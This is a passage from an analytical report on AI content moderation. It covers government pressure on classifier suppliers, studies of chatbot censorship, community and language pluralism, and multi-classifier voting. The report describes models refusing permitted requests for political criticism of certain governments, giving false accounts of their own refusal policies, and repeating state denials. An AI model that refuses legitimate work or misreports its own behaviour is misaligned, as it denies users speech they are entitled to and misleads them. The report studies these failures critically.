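Officials have already used this approach on payment companies. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site that he said helped sex traffickers. Both did so within days. Dart had sued another site, Craigslist, over similar adverts some years earlier and lost. Writing to the card companies did not require him to show a court which adverts were illegal. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court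 held that his campaign was an unconstitutional attempt to suppress speech and ordered him to stop. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* cites the case as a forerunner of *Vullo*.

How hard a supplier resists government pressure probably depends more on what it stands to lose than on its size. A large company has lawyers and can attract press attention, so it can resist more easily than a volunteer who runs a forum and might give in to any official letter. But Visa and Mastercard had these advantages and still gave way quickly. *Vullo* offers an explanation in a passage that Techdirt quotes, which says that intermediaries "will often be less invested in the speaker's message" than the speaker is, and so less willing to anger a regulator. A supplier that gives its moderation endpoint away, as OpenAI does, earns nothing directly from defending a stranger's post. It may also have government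 contracts or a pending merger to protect.

In an invented example, 100 forums each carry 1% of the posts on small services. An official who presses one forum succeeds 80% of the time, which affects 0.8% of posts on average. All 100 forums use the same supplier, which gives in only 10% of the time, and 60 of them keep its default settings. Pressing the supplier therefore affects 6% of posts on average (0.10 × 60%), or 7.5 times as much per attempt. The official loses this advantage if pressing the supplier takes 7.5 times as much effort, or if the supplier gives in less than about 1.3% of the time. Pressing the supplier is also riskier for the official, because nine attempts in ten fail.

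Concentration may do even more to keep the official's demand secret. If each of the 100 forums has an independent 5% chance of publicising it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If a single supplier had a 50% chance of publicising each demand, ten times that of each forum, half of all demands would still stay secret.

A change that a supplier makes to its classifier for an official is harder to notice if it is narrow. A platform can keep 1,000 posts that its moderators have approved and run them through the classifier every week. If the number flagged jumps from 20 to 50, somebody will probably investigate. This test works well if the supplier has lowered the threshold for flagging posts. It works badly for a narrow change, such as training the classifier to treat one protest slogan as extremist, because the slogan may appear in none of the saved posts. Narrow changes are also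 the ones a censor is most likely to want. A platform can prevent later changes of either kind by running an open-weight model itself, but this does not protect it against a bias already in the model.

The largest networks build their own classifiers, so a government that wants to suppress a story nationwide would have to press Meta or Google directly. Other platforms can override their supplier's defaults. Both facts greatly reduce what an official could gain from pressing a supplier. The argument that officials could censor through a supplier is still persuasive for small services that keep the defaults, although there is no documented case of an official making a supplier change a moderation classifier.

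### Government pressure on AI companies

Governments press AI companies about what their models produce, and not always to restrict more. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship" and invited people to describe how platforms had banned them or limited their reach. A month later Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for records of contacts with the Biden administration about restricting AI.

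A government can legitimately investigate past jawboning. However, the commission can investigate companies and Congress can subpoena them, so a nervous supplier might take these inquiries as a hint to flag less. An invitation to comment is very different from the deal that Vullo allegedly offered. Pressure to leave posts up does not silence the people who wrote them, but it can still affect who speaks because, as Wisniak notes, people who face unchecked abuse often censor themselves or leave.

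President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", has more direct consequences. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor whose model violates them can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a buyer can normally choose what it buys. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid, so its idea of neutrality is itself political. If a developer finds it cheaper to train one model for all customers than a separate one for the government, the order could influence classifiers that private platforms build on that model.

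China regulates the output itself. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the national image. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical targets for refusals. Developers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. They should keep another 500 that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, and it should refuse no more than 5% of those.

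These rules would fail the Article 19 test wherever they protect the government from criticism, because that is not one of the permitted aims. They do not apply to a forum in Brazil that downloads a Chinese open-weight model, but the developer may have trained the model to satisfy them.

### Chinese models and Chinese subjects

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues looked for such effects in chatbot answers from 15 models in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They assembled 1,118 questions and statements on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive or risky subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They ran downloaded models on their own machines and reached the others through servers in up to 12 countries, depending on where each supplier offered its service. They collected over 700,000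 responses.

The researchers counted a response as moderated if the model refused, dodged the question, buried the answer in warnings or gave false information. On material about China, the three downloaded Chinese models moderated 36% of their responses, compared with 22% for the other downloaded models. DeepSeek's online service moderated 47%, compared with 20% for the other online services. When asked about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, Alibaba's Qwen 3 replied that the Chinese government had always pursued religious freedom.

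Running DeepSeek on one's own servers appeared to reduce moderation on some subjects. On Chinese religion, DeepSeek moderated 41% of responses online and about 24% when the researchers ran it themselves, compared with 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. If these figures are right, part of the restriction is in DeepSeek's online service and part is in the downloadable model. However, the paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek's overall results. The downloaded version is more evasive according to the abstract but less evasive according to the detailed analysis.

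The researchers also defined moderation very broadly. When Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden to society and explained why, they counted this as moderation. Their own classifier labelled 54% of responses as evasive or softened, while Gemini and ChatGPT, used as judges, labelled about 16% that way. The comparison between Chinese and other models is therefore more informative than any single percentage, because the same definition applied to both.

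Moderation also seemed to depend on where a request came from. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its responses to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, compared with about 35% for Germany and 29% for Brazil. Suppliers may apply different rules by region. But Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat each request several times, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

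### Criticism of governments

Models from outside China also restrict political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, which had one model in the test, funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five have laws against criticising the authorities and enforce them: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of these laws applies. With four targets in each place and five repetitions,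 the design allowed for 14,000 responses, and the researchers obtained 13,524.

Two of the requests asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests when they were about the permissive places and 34% when they were about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The plausible range was wide, from 2.8 to 27 times, because there were only ten places to compare. The two groups hardly differed in how often the models refused to give a political opinion or refused requests involving violence.

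The average conceals large differences between models. The Board reports these refusal rates for eight of them.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

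Censorship laws in a developer's own country cannot generally explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4, which had the widest one, comes from an American company. Local laws do not fully explain it either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's President Erdoğan, though Turkey enforces its speech laws. Taiwan, which protects speech strongly, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

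Some refusals may come from concern for the person asking. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. But a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, and several accounts were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any of the five flyers against Xi Jinping and sometimes said it did not make such material about any political leader, but it then made all five against Donald Trump.

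The Oversight Board says the pattern could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", but acknowledges that it cannot identify the cause. If the phrase implies that a government asked for these refusals, it goes beyond the evidence. The refusals could just as easily come from training text in which criticism of certain rulers appears alongside arrests. Someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia is refused either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can correct an accidental association more easily than it can defy a government.

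### From chatbot refusals to moderation

Both studies measured what models would write, but moderation requires a model to judge what someone else has written. A model that refuses to write a protest flyer may still correctly classify one as allowed. Klyman noted that models will label hateful material they would refuse to produce. The Board also switched off the cloud companies' safety filters, so its results do not cover the tools that most resemble moderation classifiers.

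Both studies at least reached the commercial models through an interface for developers, as a platform would, and the channel can affect how much is moderated. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the developers' interface and the public website. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified 18% of the website answers as moderated for each model, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT through the developers' interface. Its judgements often differed from those of the human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain. Neither company discloses such differences, which suggests that a supplier could make one channel stricter than another without telling customers.

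In the same project, Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as another judge of which of two answers was more heavily moderated, but Google's interface blocked every attempt, citing safety. An earlier version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had helped to classify some 700,000 responses in their larger study. The two tasks were not identical, but a platform that relied on Gemini for similar work could have had its requests blocked in the same way, without any government being involved.

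A model's political caution could affect moderation more subtly by making the model more likely to mark criticism of certain governments as dangerous or false. Qwen's answer about the Uyghurs makes this plausible, since a model that repeats an official denial might label the accusation as misinformation. Researchers could test this by adapting the sentence templates that Fasching and Lelkes used. They could write critical posts that are identical except for the government named, give each model a policy that allows political criticism, and count how many posts about each government it removes.

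## Pluralism: whose standards a classifier applies

Critics of concentrated supply often say it threatens pluralism, which can mean at least three things in moderation. Platform pluralism means that services have different rules, so one allows a post that another forbids. Community pluralism means that groups within one service set their own norms. Cultural pluralism means that people who know a language and its culture judge what posts in that language mean.

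Each kind of pluralism can exist without the others. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) found that servers with rules on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, had about seven rules on average, and one had 26. If every server applied its rules uniformly to all its members and used a classifier trained on English to judge posts in Tamil, the network would have only platform pluralism.

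Reddit hosts thousands of communities run by volunteers. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) describes earlier research on removed comments in 100 of them. Some norms were universal, such as those against personal attacks, while others were specific to a group of communities or to just one. This pluralism among communities would exist even if Reddit were the only forum and everyone on it wrote in English.

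*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of cultural pluralism alone. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, but all of them applied Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. A platform that moderated this way would have one set of rules for everyone and local readers to interpret the posts.

A remedy for the lack of one kind of pluralism may not help with another. Adding suppliers could help platforms enforce different rules, but it won't help a Tamil speaker if all the suppliers train their models mainly on English. Hiring Tamil-speaking reviewers would help that person, but it would offer no alternative to someone who objects to the platform's rules themselves.

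### When two systems disagree about a post

Gomez and colleagues list inconsistency among the harms of automated moderation. They argue that if two algorithms classify the same post differently, someone is either removing protected speech or tolerating harmful speech. On this view, the wide disagreements among the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared are a defect, though a pluralist might welcome some of them.

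The argument from inconsistency works only if both platforms have the same rule. Suppose a support forum for gay men lets members use an anti-gay slur about themselves, while a school forum bans the word for everyone. The support forum wants its members to talk as they do among friends. Some pupils at the school have heard the word used as an insult, and the school's moderators often cannot tell who is joking. The same sentence can stay up on one forum and come down on the other without either forum making a mistake.

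This suggests that variation is defensible when it follows a rule that someone chose and can justify to the people it governs, but a fault when it results from an accident of training, such as the random seed or which comments were in the dataset.

A forum can test whether its written policy or its choice of supplier has more effect on verdicts by changing one at a time. It could take 100 posts in which members use the slur about themselves and run them through the same model twice, first with the support forum's rule and then with the school's. If the model follows the written rule, nearly all the verdicts should change. It could then keep the support forum's rule and replace the model, which should change hardly any verdicts. If changing the rule alters 10 verdicts and changing the model alters 40, the choice of supplier matters more than the written policy.

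The same test can expose a failure even when both forums get the same result. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's audit, so it would probably remove the sentence from both forums, which would break the support forum's own rule.

The distinction is less clear when a rule is vague. If the support forum bans only "hostile language", two models could disagree about the slur and both cite the rule, as Gemma and Qwen did with Bluesky's policy. Nobody chose that difference, but the moderators can settle it by adding the case to the rules. An accidental difference can also become a deliberate one. For example, an administrator might notice that a new classifier allows swearing, decide that members like it, and write it into the policy. And some deliberate rules are hard to justify, such as a ban on complaints about the forum owner's business. Whether someone is now accountable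 for a difference therefore matters more than how it arose.

### Whether models can learn a community's norms

Community pluralism is hard to automate if models cannot recognise local norms. Neumann and colleagues point out that the same words can mean different things in different communities, so giving a model the rules may not be enough. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that language models instructed to enforce Reddit communities' rules were only moderately accurate. The models struggled with community-specific rules that go beyond the near-universal ones against incivility and hate speech.

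*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell comments in the top 5% of their community by votes from those in the bottom 70%, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. It scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

GPT-4o had the best result of the prompted models, scoring 0.62 when it was given the comment being answered and a description of the community. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, averaged 0.74 when Goyal and colleagues trained a separate copy on each community's votes. They conclude that recognising local preferences takes community-specific training.

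The study is better evidence that examples help than that every community needs its own model. A single ModernBERT trained on the pooled votes of all 15 communities scored 0.73, almost as much as the separate copies. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from training on Reddit votes, and very little from training on a single community's votes. Votes also measure popularity, and a popular joke can break the rules.

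### Severe barriers and alternative routes

A strict rule on one forum does little damage if users can easily go elsewhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for jobs, housing and education, using legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity.

A bottleneck's severity depends on its pervasiveness, meaning the range of people and opportunities it affects, and its strictness, meaning how firmly it blocks those who fail, from a mild preference to an absolute bar. Its legitimacy is how well its operator can justify it, which depends on whether the test is accurate and suits its purpose. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck needs attention even if it is legitimate, because people who fail have few other ways forward.

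They then ask whether society needs many kinds of model, many criteria, many decision processes or many decision-makers. They consider this variety valuable only if it gives different people access to opportunities. In their thought experiment, one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. Nearly everyone gets repeated chances, even though there is only one decision-maker.

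The argument supports judging moderation by how many independent routes a person has to an audience. Fifty forums with fifty suppliers offer little choice if they all remove the same posts. One lenient classifier could leave people with more routes than ten strict ones. The table applies the framework to invented but typical barriers.

| Barrier | Pervasiveness | Strictness | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
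| A school forum bans a slur | One school | Removal | Good, because the rule is public and has a clear purpose |
| A classifier's default settings remove reclaimed slurs on 200 small forums | High among small services | Removal | Poor on any forum whose rules allow them |
| A large network shows posts containing the slur to fewer people | Millions of readers | Partial | Depends on its reasons and on whether it tells users |
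| A shared hash list blocks known images of child abuse | Most large services | Removal | Strong, if the entries are correct |

Jain and colleagues want to loosen severe bottlenecks because jobs and homes are good for the people who get them. When applied to speech, their argument covers only posts that a reasonable set of rules could permit. The barrier created by the hash list should be severe, because nobody should have an alternative route for distributing images of child abuse.

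It also gives accidental variation some value, since a post that one forum wrongly removes may stay up on another. But the first forum has still broken its own rule, and the author has reason to complain.

### When people disagree about what is toxic

Suppliers usually test a classifier against a single correct answer for each post. If six out of ten people call a comment toxic and four do not, the dataset typically records "toxic". A classifier that gives that answer is scored as correct even though it disagrees with four of the ten people, which is the fewest any classifier could disagree with.

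Researchers at Stanford measured how much this practice overstates classifiers' performance. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), they estimated how often people contradicted themselves when labelling similar material. They then filtered out that inconsistency and kept each person's most stable answer, so that the remaining disagreement reflected real differences of opinion. Measured in the usual way, models scored 0.95 for recognising toxicity, on the 0.5 to 1 scale described above. When the researchers accounted for the disagreement, the score was at most 0.73.

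Those models are old, but a better model could not remove the problem, because a single verdict cannot satisfy people who want different ones. Still, judging a platform by the lower score is harsh, because it has to apply its rules correctly even if some users dislike them. Clear rules might reduce disagreement but do not end it. Tonneau and colleagues gave their native speakers Twitter's policy, and agreement on what counted as hate was still only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

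Raters from different social groups sometimes disagree about what is toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged online comments to be more toxic than other raters did. Consulting the people whom abuse targets can therefore make moderation stricter, as well as more tolerant of reclaimed words.

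Other disagreement comes from missing information. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew it was probably in African American English. A supplier could correct such errors by giving labellers more context, but context cannot settle a difference of values, so the supplier has to decide whose answers to train on. A platform that knows its members can make that decision for them more easily than a supplier with thousands of customers.

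### What one threshold does to political debate

A uniform standard can also affect some subjects more than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated stricter moderation on 5 million US political tweets. They removed every tweet that Perspective scored above 0.8 for toxicity, about 3% of the total, and measured how much the content of the remaining discussion differed from the original.

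To do this, they used a language model to turn each tweet into 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar numbers. They compared the collections before and after removal, using a distance that combines the change in the numbers' average with the change in their spread. Removing as many random tweets as there were toxic ones made no difference. Removing the toxic tweets distorted the discussion about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, although deleting the topics removed twice as many tweets. About 96% of the measured change was in the spread.

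Insults against politicians were the most affected topic, and tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also disappeared at high rates. The distortion was similar with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and with an open-source toxicity model, so a platform could not have avoided it by switching to either.

The comparison with four topics describes only the size of the change, and no topic vanished. The measure also doesn't account for the value of what is removed, so losing a batch of threats can count as much as losing a batch of arguments. Habibi and colleagues also left out how users would respond. People who had left because of abuse might return and widen the debate again. The study does establish that a single toxicity threshold isn't neutral between subjects, because people discuss some subjects more angrily than others.

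Habibi and colleagues propose having a language model rephrase toxic tweets instead of removing them, which reduced the distortion. But their examples show that rephrasing can go badly wrong. One tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz Museum for its hospitality toward Jews and added an antisemitic insult. The model removed the insult but kept the thanks, so the hatred remained. In another tweet, the model replaced an accusation against the Prophet Muhammad with a bland remark that he had "been described in various ways", an opinion its writer had not expressed.

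### Gaps between languages

The best-known complaints about language concern Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's services. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) summarises a June 2025 session at which Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said that automated removal of Arabic "terrorist" content had been wrong 77% of the time. She also said that Meta had lacked a hate speech classifier for Hebrew although it had one for Arabic, and that it had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic from 85% to 25% during crises. These are an advocate's figures from a panel discussion, so they are weaker evidence than a published audit.

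If they are right, the accidents of training were only part of the problem, because people at Meta decided which classifiers to build and where to set the threshold. As a result, Meta enforced what was supposed to be the same policy more strictly in one language than in another, which is hard to defend to Arabic speakers.

Published tests confirm that Arabic is a weak point. Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups and calculated average precision, which summarises the share of correct flags across all thresholds. French scored 0.31, Spanish 0.28, Portuguese 0.21, German 0.12, English 0.11, Arabic and Indonesian 0.08, and Turkish 0.02. All these figures are low because only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful. Average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common, so part of the difference between languages may reflect how much hate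 people posted. English came fifth, which suggests that plentiful training data does not guarantee good results.

Sabadin and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 11 languages. They gave five open systems hateful statements without slurs or swearing, along with harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as posts quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows how well four of the systems ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers (the average of their success rates on the hateful and harmless sentences). Guessing scores 0.5 in every column.

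| Language | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen guard model | Larger Qwen guard model | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

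The low score for French speakers reflects disagreement with the test itself. They called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

Wrong flags alone would have given a misleading picture of Hindi. The larger Qwen model flagged only 19.9% of harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77.1% of hateful ones, compared with 8.6% in English. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed a larger share of hateful ones than in any language except Hindi.

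Small tests can exaggerate such gaps. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that a system with the same 10% error rate in ten languages would still show an average gap of about nine percentage points between its best and worst results if each test contained 100 posts. The larger Qwen model's gap in missed hate between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance in this test, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells moderation tools, but they used public models and test sentences. The guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, which may have lowered their scores.

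A model that cannot read Hindi will probably struggle with Urdu too, because the everyday spoken forms are largely the same language and many people type both in Latin letters. For African languages, Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, a set of hate-speech collections in 15 languages labelled by native speakers. Performance on these collections depended heavily on the language. Tonneau and colleagues examined tweets from Nigeria and Kenya, where the best classifiers scored 0.05 and 0.10, against 0.07 for the United States. But they chose these countries because English dominates there, so the scores are little evidence of how well classifiers handle Hausa or Swahili. Neither study tested Hebrew.

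### Whether a strong general model serves small languages better

Defenders of large suppliers can argue that a local model may be worse. A company that trains a model on a hundred languages can use data from one language to improve moderation in another, while speakers of a small language may lack the money and labelled posts to train a good model themselves. Cultural pluralism would then depend on the same few suppliers that critics want to avoid relying on.

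Tonneau and colleagues provide some support for this. Perspective outperformed popular open-source classifiers, many of them built for a single language, in 11 of 12 languages and countries. However, it had few competitors. For Indonesian and Portuguese, the only alternative was a model from one research group, which had also made models for five of the other languages. Perspective beat models that anyone could download, but native speakers with proper funding could build better ones. Jigsaw is also about to close Perspective, so its users will lose the best tool in the comparison.

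*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, had more mixed results. Google's general-purpose Gemma was competitive overall, while Sealion, a model built for the region, did notably well in some languages. Several open-weight models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Training the models further on local social media posts reduced wrong flags, but made overall performance worse in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. Wisniak reports that small community-led models can match larger ones, but the examples are translation and sentiment analysis, not moderation.

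The tests by Sabadin and colleagues are the best evidence against the reply. Moving from the small Qwen model to the larger one raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but barely helped in Arabic and didn't help at all in Hindi. In Hindi, an older toxicity classifier did better than any of the guard models. A stronger model can improve the average while leaving the worst-served languages further behind. These guard models had at most about 8 billion parameters, though, and the leading general models of late 2026 might do much better. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested a large model, GPT-5.1, it caught most hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others.

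A platform can also combine a general model with local judgement. In the Twitter data, the 3.2% of tweets that the classifier scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets, so native speakers could review those first and decide themselves. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in German this way would cost about $21 million a year.

Staffing therefore matters as much as the choice of model. Using the moderator numbers X reported in 2023, the researchers estimated that human review would substantially reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Although Perspective ranked Spanish tweets much more accurately than German ones, Spanish speakers would still have got less protection because X had too few moderators for the number of posts they wrote.

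## Using several suppliers or openly available models

A common answer to dependence on one supplier is to use more than one, which can mean four arrangements. A platform can keep a standby supplier for emergencies, take a vote among several classifiers on each post, or send appeals to another company's classifier. Alternatively, each platform can use a single supplier, as long as different platforms choose different ones.

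| Arrangement | What it mainly helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standby supplier | Outages and withdrawals | Errors, and the main supplier's control over everyday verdicts |
| Vote among several classifiers | Errors peculiar to one classifier, and one supplier's control | Errors that most of the classifiers share |
| Second supplier for appeals | Arbitrary removals, for users who appeal | Removals that nobody appeals, and missed violations |
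| Different suppliers for different platforms | Posts that disappear everywhere, and one supplier's control over many services | Each platform's own outages and errors |

### A supplier in reserve

Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from failures at a cloud host they share, the joint outages will total more than four hours a year. A platform therefore needs to know what its backup supplier runs on. For example, Vettly's replacement for Perspective uses OpenAI's classifier, so it would be a poor backup for OpenAI's own endpoint.

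The platform also has to choose the standby classifier's thresholds before it needs them. It can do this by running a few thousand recent posts through both classifiers every month. A sudden change in how often the two disagree would also suggest that one supplier has retrained its classifier.

Having a backup supplier makes a platform's threat to leave its main supplier more believable, which may discourage the main supplier from raising prices or changing its terms. But in normal operation, the main supplier's classifier still screens every post.

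### A vote of two out of three

Voting affects everyday decisions. Suppose three classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of permitted posts, and a platform removes a post when at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the chance that two particular classifiers flag a permitted post and the other does not is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95. There are three such pairs, and all three classifiers may also flag the post:

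wrong removals = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

That is about a seventh of the rate for one classifier. If each classifier also misses 20% of violations, the vote misses a violation when at least two of them do:

missed violations = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so these figures overstate the benefit of voting. If the three classifiers always agree on a random half of posts and err independently on the rest, wrong removals are half of 5% plus half of 0.725%, or about 2.9%. Missed violations rise to 15.2%. The vote still makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single classifier, but it cuts wrong removals by 43% instead of 86%.

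The platform can also require one flag or three.

| Rule for removing a post | Wrong removals, independent errors | Wrong removals, half shared | Missed violations, independent errors | Missed violations, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Any of the three flags it | 14.3% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Two of the three flag it | 0.725% | 2.9% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
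| All three flag it | 0.0125% | 2.5% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

Having several classifiers vote can increase errors on posts that most of them misjudge. If each of three independent classifiers wrongly flags 70% of posts containing a reclaimed slur, a two-of-three vote removes 78.4% of them. Which classifiers vote therefore matters more than how many do. Tieman and Markou explain why with a distinction from ecology. Spare components protect a system only if they respond differently to the same disturbance, so adding a reviewer with the same weakness only makes the system appear safer. A platform can look for such weaknesses by testing candidate classifiers on posts that its moderators found difficult.

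Voting also limits what one supplier can do alone. Suppose a supplier, under pressure from an official, retrains its classifier to flag every post that contains a certain protest slogan. A platform using only that classifier would remove all of them. In a two-of-three vote, at least one of the other two classifiers would also have to flag a post for the platform to remove it. If those two each wrongly flag 5% of permitted posts with the slogan, and their errors are independent, the platform would remove 9.75% of those posts.

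Running three classifiers on every post roughly triples the cost. A platform can save money by running the third only when the first two disagree, which would happen for about 99,500 posts in the earlier example of a million posts with 20,000 violations. It could save much more by running one classifier on every post and the other two only on the 65,000 posts that the first one flags. If the platform then removes a post only when at least one of the other two also flags it, wrong removals fall to about 0.5%, but missed violations rise to 23.2% because nothing rechecks the posts that the first classifier passed.

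Researchers already use such votes to label training data. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max to put each chatbot prompt or response about finance, medicine or law into one of 13 categories of harm or label it harmless. They picked models from different developers so that all three would be less likely to misread the same technical term, and kept a text only if at least two models chose the same category. This rule excluded 4.8% of the specialist texts.

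The low figure shows that the models usually agreed, but they could have agreed on wrong answers. Choi and colleagues could discard posts that divided the vote, but a platform cannot. If one model calls a post violent, another calls it harassment and the third calls it hateful, all three labels support removal, but the platform still has to decide which rule to cite to the author.

### When every platform uses the same vote

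If every platform uses the same vote among models, the result is still a monoculture, because they all remove the same posts. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring, and call such a combination of models an ensemble. In their simulations, firms that all used one ensemble hired better candidates on average than firms that each used a separate algorithm. This was because the ensemble used all the available information in every decision, while each separate algorithm used only part of it.

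The table uses the example of a million permitted posts submitted to three platforms to show what moderation would gain and lose from such an ensemble. Each platform either uses its own classifier, which wrongly removes 5% of them, or follows the two-of-three vote.

| Errors | What the platforms use | Total wrong removals | Posts removed from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A different classifier each | 150,000 | 125 |
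| Independent | The same vote | 21,750 | 7,250 |
| Half shared | A different classifier each | 150,000 | about 25,100 |
| Half shared | The same vote | about 85,900 | about 28,600 |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, a shared vote shuts out 58 times as many posts from every platform, although it makes far fewer mistakes in total. If half the verdicts are already shared, it shuts out only about 14% more posts from every platform and makes 43% fewer mistakes. The objection to a shared vote is therefore much weaker if classifiers already fail on many of the same posts.

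If one vendor runs the vote for every platform, it can replace a member model or change the number of flags required. That makes the vendor a single point of control, even though the models come from three companies. Platforms can avoid this by running their own votes with different members and thresholds.

Using different suppliers across platforms would preserve more outlets for speech, but no platform can bring that about alone. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help in hiring, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. The incentive is weaker for a small forum, which gains only a few posts by allowing what other sites wrongly remove. An exception might be a service that attracts a whole community, such as artists whose work other platforms keep labelling as pornography.

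### A second opinion on appeal

When a user appeals, running the same classifier again will usually produce the same decision. A different supplier's classifier may correct a decision that depended on chance or on an oddity in the first classifier's training data.

In the example of a million posts, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 permitted posts causes 49,000 wrong removals if the platform acts on every flag. Suppose users appeal a tenth of these removals. A second classifier with the same error rate would restore about 4,650 of those 4,900 posts if its errors were independent, but only about 2,300 if it repeated the first classifier's verdict half the time. Either way, the other 44,100 posts would stay down because nobody appealed. Appeals against removals would also not uncover violations that the first classifier missed.

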